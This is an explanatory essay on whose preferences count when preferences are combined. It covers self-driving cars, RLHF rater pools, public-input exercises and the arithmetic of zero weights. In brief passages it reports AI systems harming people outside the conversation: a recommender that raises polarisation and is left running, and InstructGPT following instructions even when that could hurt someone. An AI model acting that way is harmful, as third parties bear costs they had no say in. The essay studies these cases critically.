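# Is it neutral to leave non-users, future people and animals out when preferences are combined?

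## What does it mean to leave someone out when preferences are combined?

Preference aggregation combines many individuals' preferences into one ranking or decision. It happens through ballots in elections and purchases in markets. Economists also do it in cost-benefit studies, where they add up what a policy is worth to different people, and AI developers do it when they train a system on many users' choices or ratings. Someone must first decide whose preferences to include. The usual practice is to include those of people who are present and can answer, which leaves out people who do not use the system, people not yet born, and animals. Scholars disagree about whether leaving them out is a neutral default or a value judgement.

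Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, describes a self-driving car that can travel faster, which saves its occupants time, or slower, which saves energy and spares almost everyone else some pollution. The occupants may pick the setting themselves. If they don't, the software uses a default learned from the way they usually drive. Baum cites a study in which the energy efficiency of such vehicles varied by 13% per mile depending on how engineers programmed them. That difference is a modest amount of fuel for one car but an enormous amount across a worldwide fleet.

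The designers in this example chose to learn only from the car's occupants. Nobody decided that pollution doesn't matter, but the data leave out the people who breathe the exhaust. So a car that matches its occupants' tastes perfectly may still go faster than it would if the designers had asked everyone on the street.

Baum uses the example to separate three decisions that a designer (whoever sets the aggregation rules) must make: standing, measurement and aggregation. Baum writes about people's ethical views, but the same decisions arise for preferences of any kind.

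In law, standing is the right to take part in a case. Here it means having one's preferences or interests included in the aggregation. Only the car's occupants have standing.

Measurement is the procedure for finding out what each individual on the list prefers. Baum imagines an environmentalist who also drives fast. A car that records her driving will learn to speed, while one that gives her a questionnaire will learn to save energy, and either method arguably finds her true view. The choice of method can greatly change the result. Baum points to a review of 41 studies of discount rates, the yearly percentages by which people mark down future gains and losses. The rates ran from minus 6 percent, at which the future counts for more than the present, to infinity, at which it counts for nothing. Much of that spread seems to come from differences in how the researchers measured the rates.

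Aggregation in the narrow sense is the last step, when the designer combines the measured preferences. If three people each rank three drive modes differently, majorities can prefer the first mode to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, so majority voting yields no winner. Frequent users can also skew the result. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever wrote to it, and a small group of persistent users taught it obscenities that many other people did not want. A car that updates its defaults after each trip would likewise give a daily commuter far more influence than someone who rides once a month.

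According to Baum, writers on AI ethics have worked mostly on measuring preferences, and social choice theorists (who study how groups can decide from individual preferences) mostly on aggregating them. Standing, the question of whose preferences are included, comes before both. A better questionnaire or a fairer voting rule does not help someone who has been left out, whether or not being left out is the same as having a weight of zero in the final sum.

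### Who is missing, and why

An absent party is anyone who is affected by a decision but whose preferences nobody collects when making it. Non-users, future people and animals are absent for quite different reasons.

Of the three groups, non-users are the easiest to reach. The neighbour downwind of the road and the cyclist beside the car could fill in the same questionnaire as the car's occupants. They are missing because a company gets its data from the people who use its product, and asking anyone else costs extra.

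Future people are missing because they do not exist yet, so nobody can survey them, watch what they buy or scan their brains. Baum sees perhaps only one way to include their views, which is to have a proxy who is available now state what they would want. People use proxies in ordinary votes too, but an absent voter picks a trusted associate and can complain afterwards, and an unborn person can do neither. Future people could also vastly outnumber those alive now, since Earth should stay habitable for roughly a few billion more years.

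Animals do exist, and researchers can observe their behaviour and scan their brains. But a cow or a frog cannot answer questions, and human designers don't know what it is like to be one, so Baum expects designers to rely on sweeping assumptions when they interpret the data. Robots already manage livestock on some farms. A robot that learned its values only from people would continue the present treatment of the animals, and could worsen it if management's outlook replaced whatever empathy the farmhands had. A robot that also learned from the livestock might find gentler methods without reducing production. It might also find unavoidable trade-offs, and Baum allows that in the extreme case it could conclude that the animals should go free.

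So the excuse "we could not ask them" is sound for future people, partly sound for animals, and no excuse at all for non-users.

### Having a say and having one's interests counted

"Leaving someone out" can mean denying them a say or ignoring what happens to them. In the United States, for example, nobody under 18 votes, and about a quarter of the world's population is under 15, as Baum notes. Yet almost everyone would think a government monstrous if it ignored children's health or schooling. Children's interests count even though they have no say, largely because their parents vote and care about them. Baum therefore thinks that excluding children may do little damage, but is much less confident about excluding future generations, since people tend to value them less than the present.

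The idea of counting someone's interests without giving them a vote has a long history in economics. Robinson (1990), in *Philosophical Origins of the Social Rate of Discount in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, traces part of it to the economist Arthur Pigou, who wrote in 1920 that government is "the trustee for unborn generations as well as for its present citizens". A trustee looks after the beneficiaries without polling them, and so has to judge what is good for them.

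Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, draws the same distinction for AI, between a system that follows people's preferences and one that serves their interests, since what a person wants may not be good for them. A system built to serve interests could take account of a calf even though the calf can't say what it prefers. But somebody else must then decide what the calf's interests are, which gives that person a good deal of power.

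Suppose the car's designers add a fixed penalty for energy use to whatever the car learns from its occupants. The penalty favours a lower speed, which reduces pollution. The car now takes some account of the neighbours' interests, though they still have no say because nobody has asked them what they prefer. Someone who objects to the original car might therefore want the neighbours to have a vote, or might want the penalty, and an argument for one is not automatically an argument for the other.

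### Three senses of "neutral"

The word "neutral" is just as ambiguous. Political philosophers have argued for decades over whether a liberal state should be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life. Will Kymlicka's *Liberal Individualism and Liberal Neutrality* (1989) is an influential attempt to clarify what that would mean. Patten's *Liberal Neutrality* (2012) describes the conceptions of neutrality then in use and adds another. These conceptions also apply, with some adaptation, to rules about whom to count.

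A rule has neutrality of justification if the reason for it relies on no contested value. Patten's example is a legislature that establishes the majority's church to strengthen the authority of the state, without any view on whether the church's doctrine is true. The reason doesn't depend on any religious view, but an official church looks plainly partial, so Patten concludes that this kind of neutrality is too easy to satisfy.

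A rule has neutrality of effect if it leaves no party better or worse placed than another. Hardly any rule meets this standard. Patten, following Kymlicka, observes that even basic liberties make boring and unpopular ways of life harder to keep going, because people are free to leave them.

A rule has neutrality of treatment if it applies the same test to every party. Patten imagines a town that lets any group sign up to use a field for any team sport. The town's rule is neutral in this sense because softball players and cricketers get the same right, even though there are too few cricketers to form a team and they gain almost nothing. A state that taxes the goods used in one way of life at 15% and those used in another at 25% is not neutral in this sense, even if nobody changes their habits as a result.

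The occupants-only car lacks neutrality of effect, because the neighbours do worse than they would under a rule that included them. Whether it has neutrality of justification depends on the reason the designers give. "These are the data we have" sounds free of values, while "the owner paid for the car" relies on a view about what ownership entitles people to do. The church example suggests that we shouldn't put much weight on a reason just because it sounds innocent.

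Neutrality of treatment is harder to judge. The designers apply the same test to everyone, which is whether they are in the car, and the neighbour is free to buy a ride. Patten considers a similar defence in the case of a town that spends public money on an expensive lacrosse facility and tells objectors that anyone may take up lacrosse. The rule is formally the same for all, but Patten still counts it as a departure from neutral treatment, because the town helps one pursuit and offers nothing comparable to people who care about other things. A company that learns only from its users could likewise reply that anyone may sign up. A neighbour can act on that offer, but animals and people not yet born cannot.

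Patten also separates being neutral from being right. People can have partial reasons for neutrality. For example, the United States might stay out of a quarrel between Denmark and Norway to keep its friendship with Sweden. Patten also treats neutrality as a weighty consideration that other values can sometimes outweigh. Liberals defend basic liberties even though they know these liberties are not neutral in effect. Whether a rule about standing is neutral and whether it is justified therefore have to be argued separately.

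### Marglin's axiom and Baum's reply

The economist Stephen Marglin gave the bluntest defence of counting only those who are present. In a 1963 article on discount rates, which Baum quotes, he called it "axiomatic" that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of the present members of the body politic.

This was part of a dispute over how governments should weigh the future. At the 10 percent discount rate that US agencies had to use when Robinson was writing, a benefit of 100 dollars fifty years away counts as about 85 cents today. The choice of rate still affects policy. According to an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the official US estimate of the damage done by a ton of carbon dioxide fell to 7 dollars or less in Donald Trump's first term and rose to 190 dollars under Joe Biden, and much of the change came from discount rates. Pigou had thought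 citizens' impatience irrational and wanted government to correct for it. Marglin, as Robinson recounts, called that "authoritarian". The charge is understandable, because an official who overrules living voters on behalf of unborn ones is acting for people who can never confirm that they wanted it.

Marglin's position is also less harsh than the quotation suggests. Marglin and fellow economist Otto Eckstein held that people want a lower discount rate for public projects than they apply to their own purchases, and that governments should look to politics as well as markets to find it. Future people can then benefit from present citizens' concern for them, but the extent of that concern is uncertain. Viscusi (2007), in *Rational Discounting for Regulatory Analysis*, suggests that citizens who expect their descendants to be richer may feel justified in considering only their own generation.

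Marglin's sentence is about whose preferences a government reflects. Marglin denies future people a say but doesn't claim that their welfare is worthless, so Baum reads too much into the sentence by offering it as an example of the view that future generations may have no value at all. The editors of a 2007 symposium, whom Crespi (2011) quotes, reported that most analysts think future generations should count, and most likely count equally with the living. Marglin's sentence doesn't directly conflict with that view, because one can hold it and still think only the living should vote.

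The political philosopher John Rawls objected to the appeal to democracy. In the passage Robinson quotes, Rawls finds nothing sacrosanct in a public decision about how much to save for the future, and thinks it is more open to question because the people it harms are absent. A person can believe that the majority has wronged its descendants and still be a democrat.

Seth Baum argues that designers cannot avoid choosing values by having an AI system learn them from society, because someone must decide whom the system learns from before the learning begins, much as men had to vote to let women vote. Gabriel likewise points out that the makers of a system that learns values from data must still decide whose data to use. Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, similarly conclude that combining many people's views only relocates the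 underlying moral commitments, often to a place where they are hard to see. The advocacy group Animal Ethics, in *Why current language models should align with the consideration of all sentient beings* (2026), makes the point about animals, calling their exclusion "not technical, but normative".

If that argument works, it establishes that somebody makes a choice, but not which choice is right, and Baum accepts that decisions about standing need their own justification. Wider lists have difficulties too, because the living could be hopelessly outnumbered if every future person had an equal vote. A follower of Marglin could grant that counting only present members is a choice and defend it as the one that democracy requires. But the usual practice also leaves out people whom this defence would count. Marglin was writing about a government and its citizens, and the neighbour who breathes the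 car's exhaust is a present member of the body politic.

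## Whose preferences do AI developers collect today, and whose are missing?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict the next word in vast amounts of web text. This makes them fluent, but it doesn't make them do what people want. Most developers address this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers those people would rate highly. Somebody has to choose who judges the answers, so the question of standing from the self-driving car example applies here too.

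### How a person's ranking changes the model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version of RLHF that OpenAI used to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. First, contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained an existing model, GPT-3, to imitate those answers.

Next came the comparisons. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor saw between four and nine answers from the model and ranked them from best to worst. Ranking four answers gives six pairs, and ranking nine gives 36. The researchers used the pairs to fit a reward model, a second network that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. They fitted it by making the following loss, averaged over all the prompts, as small as possible:

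$$L = -\frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{a \succ b} \ln \sigma\big(s(a)-s(b)\big)$$

Here $K$ is the number of answers the contractor ranked, $s$ is the score from the reward model, and the sum runs over every pair in which the contractor put answer $a$ above answer $b$. The fraction in front divides by the number of pairs, so a prompt with nine answers counts no more than a prompt with four. The function $\sigma$ turns the gap between two scores into a probability. The predicted chance that a contractor prefers the first answer is 50% if both score the same, and about 88% if the first scores two points higher. Minimising the loss raises the scores of the answers contractors preferred relative to the ones they ranked lower.

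Finally, the language model answered about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a training algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the language model from drifting too far from its starting point, since a model can otherwise learn to exploit flaws in the reward model. No human rated anything in this step, because the reward model's scores replaced the contractors' ratings.

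Each pair in that sum records a contractor's choice, so only the contractors' preferences count. Someone who ranked nothing adds no term, and the scores move towards what that person would have chosen only where a contractor happened to choose the same way. A better training algorithm would follow the contractors more closely but wouldn't include anyone else's preferences. For this reason, Chalkidis (2025) argues in *Decoding Alignment* that the choice of objectives and data does far more than the choice of algorithm to determine what a model ends up aligned with.

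### Who does the ranking

About 40 contractors did this work for InstructGPT. OpenAI hired them through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. According to Chalkidis, 53% were based in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States, three quarters were under 35, and 90% had a university degree. They had also passed a screening test that partly measured how often their judgements agreed with the researchers', so people who disagreed with the researchers were less likely to be selected.

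The contractors had to work out what the person who wrote a prompt wanted, using the researchers' instructions, so their judgments did not simply reflect their own tastes. Ouyang and colleagues describe the model as aligned to the contractors' preferences, to the researchers' own preferences through the instructions they wrote, and to what OpenAI's customers thought worth asking. Those customers came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees. The researchers capped each customer at 200 prompts, which limits the kind of takeover by heavy users that ruined Tay.

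The contractors who rated outputs for InstructGPT seem to be fairly interchangeable. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second set who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test, and this set preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first. The researchers also divided their contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the fifth group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. But both sets of contractors came from the same two vendors, so these results are little evidence of what people who don't do such work would prefer.

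Other evidence suggests that results can depend a good deal on whose answers are counted. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed inconsistent raters from existing feedback data. This flipped the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. They treat this as a measurement problem, because many of the removed answers may not have expressed a real preference. That is probably right, but deciding whose answers are too noisy to keep also means deciding whom to count. The experiment did not test the effect of adding groups that developers had never asked.

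Developers' current practices are harder to establish. Chalkidis reviewed the public documents for six model families from five companies, up to GPT-5 and Claude 4 in 2025, and found that OpenAI had published nothing further about its raters since InstructGPT. In its early research, Anthropic used only workers in the United States, 68% of them White, and let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" largely as they saw fit. It also first trained its reward models on votes from Reddit and Stack Exchange, which gave people who had voted on those sites some influence over the chatbot. Anthropic's later documents mention outside platforms that manage the workers but don't describe the workers themselves. Google reports considering diversity of age, gender and ethnicity for "certain" data projects, but doesn't make clear whether these include collecting preferences.

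Some research datasets are much broader. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), researchers collected preferences from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and told them to rank answers by personal opinion alone. This comes closer to asking the public than having people guess what a customer wants. Even so, every participant came through a commercial labelling platform, which paid 28 to 90 dollars an hour depending on education and country.

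### What is known about non-users

More than one billion people, roughly one in eight, use standalone AI systems each month, according to figures compiled in *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026). Google's AI search summaries reach more than two billion people. "Non-user" is therefore hard to define, because many people who have never opened a chatbot read AI-written text every week. Their reactions to it don't appear in any chatbot's logs.

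Developers who hire raters online will get almost nobody who has never used a chatbot. Zhou, Gligorić and colleagues (2025), in *Attention to Non-Adopters*, cite a national survey from June 2025 in which 66% of Americans had never used ChatGPT and 20% had never heard of it. That September, Zhou and colleagues asked 500 Americans on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants, whether they had ever used a chat model. Fewer than 5% said they never had. The two questions differ slightly, because somebody who had only used Gemini would count as a non-user in the first survey and a user in the second, but that seems unlikely to explain most of a gap of around 60 percentage points.

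This matters partly because non-users want different things from users. Zhou and colleagues surveyed 94 people who used chatbots at least a few times a week and 136 who used them once every couple of months or less, asking each to pick the three kinds of task that mattered most. The infrequent users were more than four times as likely to choose physical tasks and 60% more likely to choose caring for others. The regular users more often chose writing, creative work and help with technology. Women were 30% less likely than men to be regular users, and rural residents were 40% less likely than city dwellers.

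Longer interviews with 23 people who rarely or never used chatbots suggest that many weren't refusing on principle. One had quit a nursing degree because of trouble with computers, and another couldn't find a dentist because the booking websites didn't work. Several wanted to learn to use a chatbot and had nobody to teach them.

I would expect a developer to find this useful, because it describes customers the company doesn't have yet.

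The survey is weaker evidence about people who are affected by AI but don't use it, such as a job applicant whose CV a model screens. It asked what people wanted help with, and someone who wants help with childcare can also have firm views on whether software should reject job applications. All the participants had internet access, so even this study of non-users misses people who are offline.

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) covers ten outside teams that the company paid to test ways of involving the public. Some teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists were more supportive of how the models behaved. Most teams had serious difficulty recruiting people with limited access to digital technology. OpenAI gives no figure for the difference in attitudes, but it is a problem for developers because the people who are easiest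 to reach also seem more likely to approve of the models.

Zhou and colleagues call the focus on existing users "not neutral", because it builds the preferences of a tech-savvy group into the models. They mainly mean that its effects aren't neutral, and their evidence supports this reasonably well. A developer could agree and still say that it focused on existing users only because of cost. They propose recruiting more non-users and giving their answers extra weight, which leaves the developer to decide how much extra.

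### Asking the public

Developers have also collected preferences from people other than hired raters. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, judged how chatbots should behave. Participants had to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. OpenAI mentions other entry criteria without listing them. Participants' AI usage varied widely.

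Each participant saw between five and 20 prompts and ranked four possible answers to each. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

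The 80% agreement is only limited evidence that wider consultation would change little. OpenAI chose the prompts and models wrote the answers, so participants could only disagree about matters the company had raised. The model that ranked the answers had also already learned from data on human preferences, as OpenAI acknowledges. Its agreement with a new group of people who read English and take online surveys is reassuring about that group's preferences, but much less so about everyone else's.

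*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) followed this up by looking at the reasons behind the rankings. The original participants had rated criteria for a good answer from minus 10 to plus 10, and could add their own. To score a new answer, the researchers multiplied each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who had rated it. A criterion that 16 people rated therefore counts twice as much as one that a single person rated equally highly. Participants didn't see the criteria that others added, so an unusual concern that only one person raised gets less weight.

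The researchers tested the scores on 685 returning participants and 297 new ones from 31 countries. In both groups, people preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. So the criteria matched the new participants' preferences about as well as those of the people who wrote them, though not very closely in either case. Hitzig and colleagues caution that recruitment channels, eligibility rules and people's willingness to take part all shaped the participant pool.

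Participants in these exercises had standing in that their preferences were aggregated, but they lacked what Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, calls procedural standing, the ability to contest or revise decisions about a system as well as supply data to it. OpenAI's staff turned the rankings into proposed rules, and after an internal review the company adopted some, deferred others and set others aside. It did not check the final proposals with the participants. The company had some reason to make the final decisions itself, because people who judge one conversation at a time may not consider the effects of giving millions of users the same answer, such as political manipulation on a mass scale.

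### Protection by written rule

People can also get some protection without ranking anything, because developers write rules about how models should treat them. Ouyang and colleagues wanted a helpful, honest and harmless model, and they defined harmless as causing no harm "to people or the environment". That definition covers people who have never used the system. On a natural reading, it also covers people born later but includes animals only as part of the environment.

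The rule was harder to put into practice. The researchers first asked contractors to mark potentially harmful answers, but stopped because this required too much guessing about how people would use the text. They switched to narrower checks, such as whether an answer contained violent content or denigrated a protected group. When a user asked for something potentially harmful, the researchers told the contractors producing the training data to put helpfulness to the user first. Truthfulness and harmlessness took priority only in the final evaluations. As a result, the model usually followed instructions even when doing so could hurt someone, which the researchers called perhaps its greatest limitation.

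Developers have since given written rules a more direct role. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model criticises answers against a list of principles, and the developer trains on the results. A model applying these principles, rather than a human rater, can then produce the comparisons in the dataset. This method can benefit people who can't rank answers themselves, such as future people, because an author can write a principle about them as easily as one about customers.

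According to Chalkidis, the constitution for earlier Claude models drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and encouraged considering non-Western perspectives. Anthropic later added a principle on respect for disability rights, which Chalkidis thinks most likely came from Collective Constitutional AI, a public-input study that Anthropic collaborated on. If so, some members of the public got a rule adopted that protects disabled people everywhere, including those who never heard of the study. Google's policy against Gemini generating child sexual abuse material likewise protects children without requiring any child to rate answers.

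Members of the public sometimes write such protections themselves. One prompt in the study by Hitzig and colleagues came from an imaginary manager who thought women were too emotional to lead and wanted a legal way to avoid hiring them. The participants' highest-rated criteria included challenging the stereotype and warning about the legal risks. On average, they gave a negative rating to a criterion that the model should help as long as its advice stayed within the law. The participants took the side of the women who might have applied for the job, even though those women had no part in the conversation. This example does not show how far absent parties can rely on such concern.

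The developer usually still decides which rules to adopt. Chalkidis found that companies often leave unclear who chose their objectives and rarely explain which objective takes priority when two conflict. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Model Spec as a guide for the company's own training and evaluation, which it revises partly in response to public feedback. But OpenAI is less willing to change rules that rank higher in the document's order of priority. A developer in this position resembles Pigou's trustee for the unborn, except that nobody elected it. It can protect people who had no say and later withdraw that protection without asking them.

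### Aligned with the user or with society?

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) draws a distinction between direct and social alignment that helps to sort these practices. A system has direct alignment if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, even if this harms others. It has social alignment if its goals are consistent with those of society more broadly, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. The paper illustrates direct alignment without social alignment through an imagined developer called Mark, whose recommendation system keeps people on a social network as intended. Mark discovers that it also sharply increases political polarisation, and leaves it running.

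The same description fits the occupants-only car and, to a large extent, a chatbot whose raters try to work out what the user wanted. Better data about users would improve direct alignment but could make social alignment worse if what users want harms other people. Rules against harm work against this effect, much like the energy penalty that the car's designers could add.

In theory, a designer could achieve social alignment with a formula that weighs the welfare of everyone affected, but Korinek and Balwit think this is out of reach in practice. They expect society to agree on a partial ranking, in which some outcomes are clearly better than others but many pairs have no agreed order, and they rely on laws, social norms and markets for much of social alignment. They also say that a designer should include those affected to the extent that society finds this desirable. This means someone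 must already have decided who belongs to society and whose view of desirability counts.

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, distinguishes insiders from outsiders more explicitly. LaCroix uses "shareholders" unusually broadly, for everyone involved in creating, deploying or profiting from a system, including its end users. "Stakeholders" are those affected, directly or indirectly, by its creation and deployment. The groups overlap, but LaCroix expects the most serious failures where they do not. On this definition, a company that consults all its users has still consulted only shareholders. Ouyang and colleagues had recognised the problem four years earlier, when they listed the broader population among those with a stake in their model and declined to claim that their contractors or customers were the right source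 of preferences.

Developers can recruit people because a system will affect them, even if they will never operate it. Mushkani describes a two-year project with 30 community organisations to improve an image generator for designing public spaces. Participants proposed 634 concepts and used workshops to reduce them to six criteria, including safety, comfort and accessibility. They then compared pairs of images, giving 37,710 judgements, many of which favoured neither image. To train the model, the researchers used majority votes to convert these judgements into pairs with a winner and a loser, a format with no natural way to record neutral judgements.

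## Is leaving a party out the same as giving it zero weight?

Critics of the usual practice say that it gives absent parties zero weight. Whether they are right depends on how the designer combines preferences, and on how much the people on the list care about everyone else. The simplest method is a weighted sum:

$$W = \sum_i w_i u_i$$

Here $u_i$ measures how good person $i$ thinks an option is, $w_i$ is that person's weight, and $W$ is the option's total score. The designer picks the option with the highest score. A cost-benefit study has this form, with $u_i$ in dollars. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that much AI alignment work rests on a similar idea, that a system serving several people should maximise the satisfaction of their combined preferences. The paper rejects this idea and proposes that AI systems follow norms that "all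 relevant stakeholders" have negotiated. This approach also requires a list of who is relevant.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for adding preferences up is in the economist John Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Harsanyi assumed that each individual's preferences and the moral ranking of options both follow expected utility theory. This theory gives every outcome a number, called its utility, and values a gamble at the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Harsanyi also assumed that if every individual is indifferent between two gambles, neither is morally better. It follows that the moral ranking orders options by a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

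In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) explain the proof with an example about fruit. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. The example compares two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, while tails gives them both coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, while tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. In both tosses, Ann has an even chance of an apple and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry. Neither of them minds which toss takes place, so the two tosses are equally good morally.

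If we set the moral value of two coconuts at zero, the value of pleasing both people must equal the value of pleasing Ann alone plus the value of pleasing Bob alone. Otherwise, the two tosses would not have equal value. Ann's weight is the moral value of moving her from her worst outcome to her best while Bob stays at his worst. Bob's weight is defined the same way.

Some people will think the second toss unfair because it always leaves one person disappointed while the other is happy. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that some philosophers reject Harsanyi's linking assumption for gambles but keep it for outcomes that are certain. I don't think this dispute matters much for standing, because both sides are arguing about how to treat Ann and Bob, who are already on the list.

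*A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (d'Aspremont and Mongin, 2018) points out that the weights in Harsanyi's original version need not be positive, so some individuals' welfare might not affect the total or might even reduce it. Theorists rule this out with a stronger condition, strong Pareto, under which an option is better overall if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Every weight is then positive. If the ranking also stays the same whenever two people swap places, and their utilities are on a common scale, all the weights are equal.

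This proof rules out zero weight only for the individuals it starts with. As is standard, d'Aspremont and Mongin begin with a given set of individuals numbered from 1 to $n$, and "everyone" in the Pareto condition means everyone in that set. If Carol lives next door to Ann and Bob and is allergic to strawberries, she doesn't appear in the proof. A designer who counts only users can therefore satisfy all of Harsanyi's conditions, including equal weights, among the users. The same ranking violates strong Pareto if the set also includes non-users. So the theorem gives a reason not to include people in the set and then give them zero weight, but it doesn't help decide who should be in the set.

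### What a weight of zero does

Suppose a company is considering a policy that would benefit 100 users by 1 unit each and harm 40 non-users by 5 units each, with the units comparable between people. Adding up the users alone gives +100, so the company goes ahead. Including the non-users' total loss of 200 brings the sum to −100, so the company should drop the policy.

If each non-user has weight $w$ and each user has weight 1, the total is $100 - 200w$. The total is negative when $w > 0.5$, so the verdict changes from accepting the policy to rejecting it once a non-user counts more than half as much as a user. Someone who thinks the company owes more to its customers than to strangers could give non-users a weight of 0.6 and would still have to reject the policy.

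For every option the company might consider, setting $w$ to zero gives the same total as deleting the non-users from the list. So in a weighted sum, leaving a party out produces the same ranking as giving it zero weight.

This has two consequences that few people would accept. First, even the largest loss to a non-user can't outweigh the smallest gain to a user. The policy would still pass if the non-users lost 5,000 units each and the users gained a hundredth of a unit. Second, a change that helps only non-users doesn't count as an improvement. If engineers found a free way to prevent all the losses to the 40 people without affecting any user, the total would still be +100, and the formula would give the company no reason to adopt it.

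A designer could fix the second problem alone by consulting non-users only to break ties among users. That rule satisfies strong Pareto for the full population. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't cover it because it violates continuity, a condition of expected utility theory that rules out infinitely large differences in importance. The rule would also do little for non-users, since the smallest gain to one user would still override any loss to them.

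Another reason to treat zero differently from other low weights is that a change of units cannot offset it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain that the unit of a utility scale is arbitrary, so an analyst can build a weight into the scale. If the analyst measures non-users' losses in units a tenth the size, their losses become 50 each, and a weight of 0.05 has the same effect as 0.5 did before. A dispute over whether non-users should weigh half as much as users is therefore partly a dispute over how to compare their losses with users' gains. A weight of zero, however, has the same effect in any units, because zero times any number is zero.

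### When users care about non-users

So far the users have cared only about themselves. Suppose instead that user $i$ values the welfare of absent party $j$ at a rate $a_{ij}$, so that a loss of one unit to $j$ is as bad for the user as a personal loss of $a_{ij}$. Write $s_i$ for what the user personally gains and $v_j$ for the welfare of the absent party. The user's full preference is then

$$u_i = s_i + \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

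and putting this into the weighted sum gives

$$W = \sum_i w_i s_i + \sum_j \Big( \sum_i w_i a_{ij} \Big) v_j$$

The term in brackets is the effective weight of the absent party $j$. It is found by multiplying each user's concern for $j$ by that user's own weight and adding up the results. It is zero only if no user cares about $j$, or if some users wish $j$ ill and this exactly cancels out the others' concern.

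In the example, the 40 non-users lose 200 units between them. A user who cares about each of them at a rate of 0.005 minds this as much as a personal loss of 1, which exactly cancels the gain from the policy. At any higher rate the policy fails, even though no non-user has a say. A rate of 0.005 is very low, since a user with that much concern would give up one unit only if it spared other people a loss of at least 200.

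This arithmetic underlies Baum's view that leaving children out may do little damage as long as their parents have standing. It also gives a designer the best reply to the charge of zero weight, which is that the sum already includes users' concern for others. That reply is true, but its strength depends on how much people care about absent parties, which is an empirical question, and on other conditions that can fail even when people are kind.

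Concern has to add up across individuals, but many people care about "the neighbours" as a single group and feel much the same whether it has four members or 40. If each user reacts only to the average loss of 5, at the same rate of 0.005, the policy's score falls by 0.025 per user and is still +97.5.

The designer also has to measure people's concern for those left out. A car that learns from how fast its owner drives will learn little about the owner's sympathy for cyclists. Contractors who rank chatbot answers by what the user seems to want may leave out their own worries about third parties.

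A left-out party's effective weight also depends on how many users care about it, which has odd results. If each user cares about a non-user at a rate of 0.005, that person has an effective weight of 0.5 when there are 100 users and 50 when there are 10,000. A panda with millions of admirers could count for far more than a frog that suffers just as much.

Adding non-users to the list can also lead to double counting. If the company gives each non-user a weight of 1 and keeps the users' concern for them in the sum, each non-user ends up with a weight of 1.5. An analyst might respond by removing concern for others from everyone's preferences, so that each person counts once. That makes sense when everyone affected is on the list, but if non-users are left off, it removes the only weight they had.

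Leaving a party out therefore sets its own weight to zero, but often not its effective weight. I don't think this makes the practice neutral, because a user's preferences count whether or not anyone likes that user, while a non-user's welfare counts only as far as users care about it.

### Assumed agreement

A designer can also describe the omission as a guess that absent people would have answered much like the people who responded. This reading is natural when the designer averages the answers instead of adding them up.

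Averaging over respondents gives the same result as assuming that everyone else matches their average. Suppose a pollster contacts all 100 people affected by a policy, 60 answer, and 42 of those approve. The pollster reports 70% support. If the pollster had also counted the 40 silent people, assuming that 70% of them approve, the 28 extra approvals would bring the total to 70 out of 100, which is still 70%. In general, if $n$ people answer with an average of $m$, and the pollster fills in $m$ for each of $k$ missing people, the new average is $(nm + km)/(n + k) = m$.

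Without this assumption, the pollster knows only that true support is between 42%, if none of the 40 silent people approve, and 82%, if they all do. Economists call these limits Manski bounds, after Charles Manski, who argued for reporting what data show before adding assumptions about what is missing. The gap between the bounds equals the share of people who didn't answer, here 40 percentage points, so polling more people at the same response rate doesn't narrow it. In this poll, a majority of those affected approves only if at least nine of the silent 40 do.

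Assumed agreement and zero weight give the same result when a policy passes if its total is positive. If the company in the earlier example assumes that non-users gain 1 unit each like the users, its total rises from +100 to +140, and the policy passes either way. The results can differ when the total has to exceed a higher threshold. If the threshold were 120 units, the company would reject the policy under zero weight and adopt it under assumed agreement. Adopting it would be worse for the non-users, because the company would be justifying a policy that harms them partly by counting benefits they don't receive.

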